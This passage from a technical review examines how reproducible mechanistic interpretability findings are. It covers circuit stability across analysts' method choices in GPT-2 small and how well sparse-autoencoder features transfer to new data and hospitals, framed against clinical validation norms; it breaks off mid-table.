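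Drawing a new sample of 1,000 prompts could change almost all of them, far more than 59, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary resampling, let alone new templates. It also doesn't cover components the procedure abstained on, so an edit within the limit could still add one of these to the circuit.

In Anani and colleagues' experiments on IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit matched the ordinary one's perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges. For images, they repeated the circuit search on unusual pictures of the same objects, and certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did with theirs.

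The accuracy figures for images are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, while the whole network was only 7% accurate. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The large gap suggests that removing the other components biased the network towards that class, and such a bias doesn't explain how the whole network normally recognises a crocodile.

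Stability under small edits to the dataset doesn't show that a circuit is correct or unique. A search that returned the same edges for every dataset would pass certification. Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with different random seeds and found that the certified circuits converged, but those seeds only changed which examples the procedure deleted. The network stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether a network trained from another seed would contain the same circuit.

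## Would two analysts find the same circuit in the same model?

Two analysts who study the same network on the same task can disagree because each has to choose a method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn to combine group elements, and Stander and colleagues later published a contradictory explanation of the same mechanism. Both papers had passed peer review. A third team then concluded that each was partly right, but that differences in method had made the two incomparable.

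### Choices that change the circuit

An analyst who looks for a circuit has to make at least five choices, and each has more than one reasonable option.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| What replaces a removed activation | Zeros: simple, and they remove everything the component contributes | An average, or the activation from another prompt: keeps the model closer to its normal state |
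| Level of detail | Whole heads and MLPs: cheap and easy to describe | Connections or single neurons: more precise |
| Token positions | All of them: needs no theory about where the work happens | Named positions: matches a theory that specifies them |
| Metric | Logit difference: focuses on the task | Divergence between full outputs: also counts side effects |
| Where to cut | A small circuit: easier to understand | A large circuit: closer to the whole model |

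In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then tested how such differences affect the score of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When they removed connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages tended to lower the score, as did removing activations at every token position. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a much higher score than taking the percentage of the averages.

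A replacement method that lowers a circuit's score on one measure can raise its score on another. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested the same 26 heads with three replacement methods. Faithfulness was 0.96 with averages, 0.91 with specially trained constants and 0.64 with activations from another prompt. But the circuit reproduced 41% of the model's mistakes with activations from another prompt, compared with 15% with averages and 10% with the constants.

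Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its weights came from a computer program, so they knew the algorithm. One connection supplies only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection falls outside the circuit, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, which puts the connection in the circuit. Both results are correct because the two replacements test different things. In IOI, replacing activations with zeros tests for everything GPT-2 small needs, including whatever makes it predict a name, while replacing them with averages tests only how it chooses between the names.

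*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an extreme case in the language model Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because their activity barely varied between questions. An analyst who used zeros would report these neurons as important, while one who used values from other questions would probably overlook them.

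The level of detail also involves a trade-off between consistency and specificity to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task, but removing one task's circuit damages an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to a task but less consistent across examples.

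Changing only the pruning cut-offs can also change most of a circuit. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graph of feature connections with nine combinations of cut-offs. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose the combinations to prune different parts of the graph, so analysts who use similar cut-offs would probably agree more.

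### 15,840 analyses of one task

Psychologists measure how much such choices matter with a multiverse analysis, in which they repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the method to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied it to IOI in GPT-2 small and registered the plan before running the main experiment.

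The grid combined seven search objectives, seven kinds of replacement, two prompt variants, five random samples of prompts, four metrics and three cut-offs. Five of the replacements also needed a corrupted prompt, which came in four types. Every option came from published work. This gave 18,480 combinations, but one search objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the other 8,279 found none that met the cut-off rule.

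A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The main version combined the circuit's location (early, middle or late layers) with its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", which came from 41.1% of the circuits, followed by "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Nine different statements occurred, and the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give the same one is 0.411² + 0.285² + …, or about 0.27. The statements therefore differed in 73.2% of pairs.

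The circuits themselves had a median overlap (Jaccard index) of 4%, but this figure mostly reflects their sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.1%. Even if every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one, the median would be only 5%. The mean overlap, which is more informative, was 14%, about half of the 29% that complete nesting would produce.

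### What standardising a choice achieves

Mahale next asked how often the statements would differ if all analysts made one of the choices in the same way.

| What the two analyses have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Cut-off | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
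| Replacement for removed activations | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The metric mattered most among the analyst's choices, but most pairs still disagreed when they used the same metric. Circuit size mattered far more, although it resulted from the cut-off rule and was not a setting in the grid.

The 27.5% is an average, and the results varied widely with circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. Among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, about 45% of same-size pairs led to different statements.

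Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes. Their statements differed in 67.7% of pairs, so the circuits from the search, at 73.2%, seemed less consistent than random ones. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 27.5% for the search and 42.3% for random circuits. A breakdown by size explains why:

| Edges | Circuits found | Different statements, search | Different statements, random |
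|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP in the model, so the program gives all such circuits the same statement. Pooling all sizes therefore makes random circuits look consistent. Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer, but the result mostly reflects the 10-edge circuits, where the search clearly beats chance. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the search still produced more varied statements than random selection did.

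### When is a circuit stable enough to file?

The EU AI Act requires companies to document their high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documents must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, applies these duties from December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

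Mahale argues that a circuit is useful in such a document only if a second analyst would file something compatible, and proposes a rule:

1. List every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish the program that turns circuits into statements.
3. Run all the combinations and find the share π* that gives the most common statement.
4. Accept the evidence if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of disagreement.

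With a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement would need a share of 80%, but its share was 41.1%. In the simplest version, which was written for people affected by a decision and had only two possible statements, the share was still only 72.9%.

An advantage of the rule is that regulators don't have to decide which method is right. But it has several gaps:

- A vague statement passes easily. "The model uses many of its components" might be true of every large circuit.
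- As written, the rule checks the share of the most common statement but doesn't require the company to file that one.
- Analyses that find no circuit don't count. If they did, the share of the leading statement would fall from 41.1% to 19.6%. Mahale does require companies to report how many analyses they discarded.
- Analysts can agree on a wrong answer, particularly if they all use the same software.

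The law may not require companies to identify circuits. Annex IV doesn't mention them. It requires a description of the system's "general logic", its main design choices and what it is meant to optimise, which a company can provide without looking inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that governance efforts rarely specify how they would use a mechanistic understanding of models. Mahale's results therefore give regulators reason to be careful with circuits as evidence, but they don't show that companies will be unable to comply.

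### How far does the 73% generalise?

The study covers one small model and one task, and the figure could be higher or lower for a different model. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

Discarding analyses also skewed the results. Nearly all the analyses that used comprehensiveness (how much removing a circuit harms the output) produced a circuit, compared with only 22% of those that used sufficiency (how well a circuit works alone). As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%. It also accounts for more than three quarters of the pairs used to calculate the 59.4% figure, so that figure is weak evidence about the other metrics.

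The program that writes the statements is a bigger concern. Changing the boundaries between size classes made little difference (70 to 77% of pairs still differed), and leaving size out reduced the figure to 57%. But every version mainly describes where a circuit is or how large it is, and none describes how the circuit chooses a name. Mahale treats "early layers" and "late layers" as contradictory, but in Wang and colleagues' account, earlier heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other one, so the two statements could describe parts of the same process. Statements about what the circuits do might match more often.

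Many of the circuits were also poor. A third of them had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, barely better than chance, so few analysts would defend them. All the search methods were gradient-based edge attribution methods. Makou and colleagues found that in larger Pythia models, circuits from one such method, EAP-IG, recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Better search methods might therefore find more similar circuits.

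Finally, Mahale gave every combination of settings in the grid equal weight, but real analysts often copy popular settings, which would make them agree more. They also make choices that no grid includes. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites studies in other sciences in which teams reached different results from the same data, and reports that AI analysts do too. Giving several teams the same model and task would test more directly whether analysts find the same circuit.

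### Could the different circuits be one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues' work on word frequency suggests a reply to Mahale, which is that circuits with few edges in common may still carry out the same computation. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. The pairs agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but some agreement is expected by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every circuit size.

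This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but weak evidence that they represent different mechanisms. GPT-2 small rarely makes mistakes on IOI, so most of the circuits' mistakes must come from what the search left out or from the replacement activations. Two incomplete pieces of one mechanism could easily fail on different prompts. Circuits that do little better than guessing would also have a kappa near zero, whatever mechanism they came from. A stronger test would keep only accurate circuits, run them all with the same replacement activations, and check whether parts of one can substitute for parts of another.

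Accurate circuits can be very different too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both solved IOI perfectly but shared only 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.04). They designed the search to avoid overlap, so the result shows that accurate circuits can differ this much, not that two analysts would normally find such different ones. The circuits may not be fully independent, because removing the first lowers the model's accuracy to 46% even though about 93% of the second remains. The second circuit may need some of the shared edges, or the model's other edges may interfere with it.

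Yavuz found alternative sets of neurons without using a method that pushes them to differ. The experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as a Lion King riddle whose answer is Scar but which requires identifying Simba first. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. In those cases, two analysts could report entirely different subsets and both be right that theirs can change the answer, but they would be wrong to call it the only one that can.

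## Do findings carry over to new data sources and hospitals?

New data can undermine a finding about an SAE feature in two ways. An SAE trained on different text or images may not contain the feature. Even if researchers keep the same SAE, the feature may no longer detect its concept in unfamiliar inputs. Both problems can arise when researchers apply a finding at another hospital.

### Does the training text change the features?

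In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suggest that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds disagree partly because researchers train them on text unlike anything the language model has learned. To avoid this, they had each language model generate the SAE training text, given only the start-of-document marker. They trained two SAEs from different seeds on this text, and two more on each of several other datasets. They then matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one-to-one and counted the matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

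The model's own text did better than collections of instructions and answers. In Pythia-2.8B, 29% of latents matched, compared with 13 to 22% for three such collections. In Pythia-1.4B there was a clear advantage over only one of the three (71% against 61%). Ordinary web text usually did slightly better than the model's own:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
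| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Each figure comes from one pair of SAEs, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Unfinished training may partly explain the large gaps between models, because the two models with the lowest agreement also had the lowest learning rates.

In five of seven models, SAEs trained on self-written text also had fewer "fake features", which is what Cho and colleagues call latents that are often active on random strings of tokens. Classifiers built on these SAEs were more accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons. But each SAE was matched only with others trained on the same text, so the matching rates show how the text affects agreement between seeds, not whether an SAE trained on one text contains the features of an SAE trained on another.

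Few studies directly test whether findings carry over to new data sources or hospitals. An appendix to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two SAEs for Pythia-70M, one trained on the RedPajama dataset and the other on the Pile. It reports discrepancies and suggests the training data as a possible cause. However, the first SAE was trained on 100 million tokens with 32 active latents and the second on 8.2 billion tokens with 16, so the training text is only one of several differences between them.

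The 26 to 59% overlap that Peng and colleagues found across datasets doesn't settle the question either, because other teams have found similar percentages when only the seed changed. A cleaner test would be to train SAEs from several seeds on each of two datasets. If SAEs from different seeds shared 30% of their latents when trained on the same text, then an overlap of 28% when trained on different texts would mean the text hardly matters, while an overlap of 5% would mean it matters a great deal.

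Training an SAE on a narrow subject seems to change what it represents. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers, then compared them with general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance and had latents for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and in one trained on general text, most of them represent common patterns.

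The study measured reconstruction and readability but not how many directions the two kinds of SAE share, so the general SAEs may contain some of the same medical features. About 94% of the examples also came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions. Hospital notes look very different, so an SAE trained on exam questions may not work well on them.

### Do features keep working on unfamiliar data?

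In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent answerability, meaning whether a language model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents:

1. Give the model 2,000 passages with questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test. Half of the questions have an answer in the passage.
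2. Record each latent's value at the last token.
3. Select the latents that best separate answerable from unanswerable questions.
4. Test the selected latents on other datasets, including yes-or-no questions, equations with an undefined variable, and questions about the ages of famous or invented people.

On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80% accurate, and a linear probe (a simple classifier that uses all the activations) reached about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied widely. In the later of the two layers tested, several latents and the probe did well on equations, and a few latents did well on the questions about people. The probe did badly on those questions, and the latents did badly on the yes-or-no questions.

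The earlier layer contained good latents for yes-or-no questions, equations and people, but the usual search, run on SQuAD, had selected others. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

The search may have been too narrow. If so, researchers could search on all but one of the datasets and test on the one they left out, much as the developers of the covid-19 model ISARIC 4C did with regions of the UK. Or Gemma 2 may have no general feature for answerability. Recognising an undefined variable and failing to recognise a name may have little in common inside the model, in which case no search would find one latent for both.

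SAE latents can also do better than the original activations on shifted data. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the outputs of three image networks, using photos from ImageNet. They trained one classifier on the SAE latents and another on the original outputs, then tested both on images of the same kinds of object in other styles. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the SAE classifier gained or lost relative to the other classifier.

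| Network | ImageNet | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Classifiers using SAE features beat those using the original outputs in only five of 12 comparisons on shifted images, although Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation. Even for DINOv2, SAE features lowered average accuracy over the four shifted sets from 67.6% to 66.7% because of a large loss on artworks. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the original outputs. Since each classifier combines many latents, its accuracy doesn't show whether any particular latent kept its meaning.

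*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) tested more directly whether meanings carry over, using medical search. Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs on the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) that a search engine uses to match questions with documents. The training data came from CURE, a collection of clinical questions and research articles. A language model described each latent from the CURE texts that activated it most. A language model then used the same descriptions to predict which texts in five other collections would activate each latent.

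The table gives results for an SAE with 64 active latents. Search quality is a score from 0 to 100 for the relevance and order of the first ten search results.

| Collection | Correlation between predicted and actual activity | Search quality, original embeddings | Search quality, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.44 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| MIRIAD (medical articles) | 0.33 | 77.2 | 68.8 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.29 | 27.0 | 22.5 |
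| Medical sciences | 0.29 | 27.8 | 22.7 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.26 | 38.2 | 31.9 |
| Biology | 0.23 | 12.7 | 8.3 |

The descriptions predicted activity better than chance in every collection, but less well than in CURE. Part of the drop may come from the scoring rule, which counts a latent as active if it is among the 20 strongest in a text. In an unfamiliar text, those 20 may include some weak and accidental activations. Five medical experts did much better with the descriptions, with a correlation of 0.81, but their test used latents drawn from the 60 with the highest scores.

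The SAE improved search in CURE but made it worse in all five new collections. With 256 active latents, the losses were smaller, and the SAE beat the original embeddings in two of the five. Bouchacourt and Brison also trained the SAE to match CURE's questions with the right documents. A dense version with the same training did worse than the original embeddings in four of the five new collections, so sparsity is probably not the main cause of the losses.

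### A health-record model and 208 hospitals

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied FlatASCEND, a small transformer that reads a patient's record as a sequence of coded events, such as a prescription or a blood test result in the top fifth of values. They used three public datasets. INSPECT covers 19,000 outpatients at one hospital, MIMIC-IV covers 425,000 admissions at another, and eICU covers 200,000 intensive care stays at 208 hospitals. FlatASCEND was trained on INSPECT and MIMIC-IV, but not on eICU.

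The team trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents on each layer. In the earliest layer, nearly half of the latents responded to a single type of event. By layer 6, the average latent responded to about 30 types, and most of these usually came from one category, such as laboratory tests. The strongest single predictor of death was a layer-6 latent for MIMIC-IV that was most active on high troponin (a sign of heart damage) and also responded to high white cell counts.

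Another SAE might not contain that latent. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs on INSPECT from three seeds, and only 21% of the layer-6 latents had a match above 0.7 across all pairs of seeds, compared with 42% in the earliest layer. Paulo and Belrose found 30% in Llama 3 8B, and Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that their own model's smaller size and narrower vocabulary explain the difference. But Paulo and Belrose also compared fewer seeds and used a stricter matching rule, so the 21% and 30% aren't directly comparable.

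Next, the team compared how well different inputs to a simple classifier predicted death. They limited the intensive care data to the first 48 hours, because later events can reveal the outcome. With complete records, which may include orders for comfort care, the SAE latents had an AUC of 0.998 on eICU. The shorter window gave more realistic results:

| Data | SAE latents | Original activations | Event counts |
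|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, one year of records | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

For the eICU mortality test, which covered 208 hospitals, the team reused only FlatASCEND itself. They trained a new SAE on its eICU activations and a new classifier on eICU patients. The result shows that FlatASCEND's activations are informative about patients in a dataset it never trained on. It doesn't show that a latent found in MIMIC-IV detects the same thing in eICU, because the test used no latents from MIMIC-IV. The AUC also pools the hospitals, so the predictions could have been poor at some of them.

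The gap between the SAE and the original activations doesn't measure transfer either. It was much larger on MIMIC-IV, which FlatASCEND had trained on, than on eICU. On MIMIC-IV the SAE latents did worse than simply counting events, so the SAE had discarded useful information. (The INSPECT row rests on only 41 deaths, so its figures are less certain.)

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether particular latents affect what FlatASCEND generates. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a clotting measure called INR, and the model's simulated patients show this effect. The team weakened or removed latents that respond to high INR. In three of four experiments, this altered warfarin's simulated effect more than changing random latents did on average, but the result was never clearly outside the range for random latents. They conclude that individual latents should not serve as biomarkers.

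Retraining the SAE at each hospital makes transfer hard to study because so few latents reappear across seeds. A latent could be missing from the new dictionary because of different patients or just a different random seed. Using the original SAE unchanged at each hospital rules out the seed as a cause.

### One unchanged dictionary at several hospitals

Only about five studies, all from 2026, appear to have fixed a set of sparse features and then tested them on data from another hospital. None covers more than a few outside hospitals, and nobody seems to have tested a circuit this way.

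The largest of these studies is *Glyph*, in which Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of disease in abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests:

1. At one site, train SAEs on embeddings of data from 14,652 patients. This produced 4,285 latents.
2. Test each latent's association with 141 diseases that began one to four years after the scan. Of 604,185 pairs, 4,463 passed a very strict threshold.
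3. Apply the same SAEs, unchanged, to other patients and check which of the 4,463 associations reappear.

| Patients | Number | Associations reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Same site, held out | 3,667 | 69.3% |
| External site 1 | 17,224 | 74.3% |
| External site 2, in another state | About 6,100 | 54.7% |

These percentages depend on sample size as well as transfer, because a real association is easier to detect in more patients. That is probably why the percentage was higher at the first external site than among held-out patients from the original site. Sample size doesn't explain the lower percentage at the second external site, which had more patients than the held-out group. The comparison isn't exact, because the second site had too few laboratory results to test the laboratory latents. Latents from radiology reports seem to have transferred worst there, apparently averaging 33.8%, which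 would put latents from scans at about 63%.

An association can also count as reproduced even when it is much weaker in the new data. One latent, which represents cirrhosis of the liver, predicted liver cancer in all four groups. A one-standard-deviation increase in the latent multiplied the odds of cancer by 2.45 at the original site and 2.55 in its held-out patients, but by only 1.73 and 1.64 at the external sites.

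Latents with a clear meaning did not always transfer. A latent for metastatic cancer had 32 associations at the original site, of which 26 replicated at the first external site and none at the second. Holland and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hospitals code diagnoses. The latent could also have failed to activate on descriptions of metastases written in another style. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the latent still activates on reports that describe metastases.

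Another latent responded to a pattern around the liver and bile ducts that the team could not fully identify. It was associated with 96 diseases, and 93 of those associations were reproduced at one external site and 73 at the other. So a latent can remain predictive at new hospitals even when researchers don't fully know what it represents.

For comparison, the team ran a similar analysis with ordinary diagnosis codes instead of SAE features. Associations based on codes reappeared less often, in 49.1% of cases among held-out patients and 63.9% at the first external site. By this measure, the SAE features transferred at least as well as diagnosis codes, which clinical researchers already use.

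In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an SAE on prostate biopsies from one centre. Pathologists grade these biopsies by the arrangement of the glands, and the researchers used pathologists' outlines to adjust the SAE so that 69 of its 2,048 latents corresponded to named patterns. Without further training, the latents for cribriform (sieve-like) glands detected that pattern in images from an external hospital with an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for a conventional network trained on the same labels. The test images came from only 21 patients, so the SAE's confidence interval is wide (0.72 to 0.98).

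The team also used a dataset in which the same biopsies were scanned on three scanners, so only the equipment changed. The grading network, which takes the SAE's latents as input, gave similar grades on Leica and Grundium scans (a weighted kappa of 0.87). Agreement between Leica and Hamamatsu scans was lower, at 0.74. In tumour tissue, the named latents made up 31% of all activity on the Hamamatsu scans and 38% on the other two.

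The usual checks on an SAE would not have revealed this problem. The reconstruction error was 25% on the Hamamatsu scans, slightly lower than on the others, and the number of active latents was normal. The SAE isn't the only cause, because a network that used the original embeddings also did worse on these scans.

Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the training several times, including with three new SAEs, and detection accuracy hardly changed for five of the six patterns. This is consistent with the finding that SAEs from different seeds learn different latents. The pathologists' labels pushed every SAE towards the same six patterns, so the detectors could work equally well even if the latents differed.

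The other tests across hospitals are smaller or harder to interpret:

- **Chest X-ray reports.** *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) uses SAE latents to steer a model that writes radiology reports. The latents came from one collection of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, and the study reused them unchanged on 3,307 cases from Indiana University. The model missed 850 fewer findings but reported 223 more false ones, the same pattern as on the original data. This is weak evidence that the latents kept their meanings, since anything that made the model readier to report abnormalities would have a similar effect.
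- **Chest CT scans.** *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) selects a few existing channels of an image network for each finding, instead of training an SAE. At another institution, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.686 with a network trained on chest scans, and from 0.733 to 0.605 with one trained on abdominal scans. The losses were similar, so using a network trained on the wrong part of the body was probably not the main cause.
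- **CT and MRI scans from ten institutions.** In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) kept three institutions entirely out of training. They report results for the three together, so we can't see how much the features' performance varied between them.

Like much of this work, two further studies lack a test at another hospital. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained and tested on a single collection of chest X-rays, and they list other institutions as untested. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) applies an unchanged SAE to later patients from the same hospital, so this is temporal validation. Of the SAE's 1,280 latents, 440 were never selected for the new patients, which the paper interprets as a sign that some concepts had disappeared.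 That would be more convincing with a count of the latents that were never selected in the original data, where only 479 were in regular use.

Some latents may fail to transfer because they represent the hospital itself, like the signals that let Zech and colleagues' X-ray networks recognise where an image came from. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, *EXPOSE* (2026) identifies latents associated with how a pathology image was acquired and suppresses them before predicting whether a cancer will return. Finding such latents requires images from more than one source. If every image came from the same scanner, a latent that responds to that scanner would always be active, and researchers could not tell it apart from a latent for ordinary tissue.

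## Which clinical norms apply to interpretability claims, and where does the comparison fail?

Six norms for testing clinical prediction models have fairly direct counterparts in interpretability.

| Clinical norm | For a circuit | For an SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the target population | List the models, kinds of prompt and interventions that the claim covers | Also say whether it covers one dictionary or any dictionary trained the same way |
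| Freeze the model before the test | Fix the edges, replacement activations, metric and cut-off | Fix the SAE's weights, the latent, its label and the threshold for counting it as active |
| Test on new patients | Use prompts that played no part in the search | Use texts that played no part in training, choosing or labelling the latent |
| Report the spread between hospitals | Give results for each template, seed or model | Give results for each seed or data source |
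| Allow for case mix | Compare results on the same types of prompt | Check whether the concept is as common, and looks the same, in the new data |
| Have outsiders repeat the test | Publish the prompts and code | Publish the SAE too |

### Naming the target and freezing the finding

The target population for a circuit includes interventions as well as prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a patching score as an average over a population of intervention tests, which depends on the pairs of original and corrupted prompts and on how the researcher chooses components. Wang and colleagues precisely specified both their templates and their replacement activations. A target population of models is harder to define because, as Trott points out, it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be. Joshi and colleagues imagine a direction that makes GPT-4 more honest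 on one set of prompts. Claims that the direction also works on other prompts, in other models or in deployment would each have a different target population.

Researchers can freeze a circuit only within one model. Across model seeds, they can freeze a rule for finding the part, such as "the head that attends most to the previous token", as Trott did. Repeating a circuit search on new prompts tests the search method, much as bootstrapping in medicine tests the procedure that built a model. Méloux and colleagues did this with 100 bootstrap datasets. Rai and colleagues ran finished circuits on other variants of a task, which is closer to external validation and shows whether a published circuit works elsewhere. About five of the hospital studies froze their features, while Sainsbury and colleagues trained a new SAE for each dataset.

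The method of measurement has to stay fixed too. Van Calster and colleagues note that a clinical model can perform worse at a new hospital that measures its predictors more carefully than the original one did. Similarly, the IOI circuit's score rose well above 100% under a more precise method that removes single connections instead of whole heads. So a different score under a new method doesn't show that the original finding failed.

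### New material and the spread of results

Most of the circuit studies at least test on new sentences from the same templates, which meets the third norm in its weakest form. Tests on new sources are rarer and have gone less well, as with the answerability latents that Heindrich and colleagues chose on one reading test. Test data also stop being independent if researchers make choices after seeing the results. Song and colleagues tried several SAE settings and reported the one with the highest agreement between seeds. They could have avoided this bias by choosing the setting on some seeds and measuring agreement on others.

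For the spread, clinical researchers often report a 95% prediction interval, the range they expect in a new setting. With results from k settings, the usual formula is

m ± t · √(τ² + s²)

where m is the average result, τ² the variance between settings and s the standard error of m. The multiplier t comes from a distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. It is 2.07 for 24 settings, 3.18 for five and 12.7 for three, and it doesn't exist for two. Holland and colleagues' study of CT scans had two external sites, so it can't support an interval for a third. Cho and colleagues had one pair of SAEs for each figure, which gives no information about spread at all.

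An average can also hide a pattern. Circuits for subject-verb agreement overlapped substantially within each of two groups of templates but hardly at all between the groups, so the average overlap describes neither case. Van Calster and colleagues criticise researchers who declare a model validated because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, since these cut-offs have no scientific basis. The cosine cut-off of 0.7 for matching latents and the proposed Jaccard cut-off of 0.8 for stable circuits are similar conventions.

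### Has the finding failed, or have the inputs changed?

Case mix alone can change a result. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formal account of when a causal result carries over. In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. They take the effect in each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

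P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here do(x) means the researchers impose treatment x, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the star marks New York.

The same formula also applies to patching. Suppose a researcher pastes one attention head's activations into corrupted prompts and counts how often this restores the right answer. Most of the prompts in the study are short, but the model's users mostly write long ones.

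| Prompts | Share in the study | Share among users | Right answer restored |
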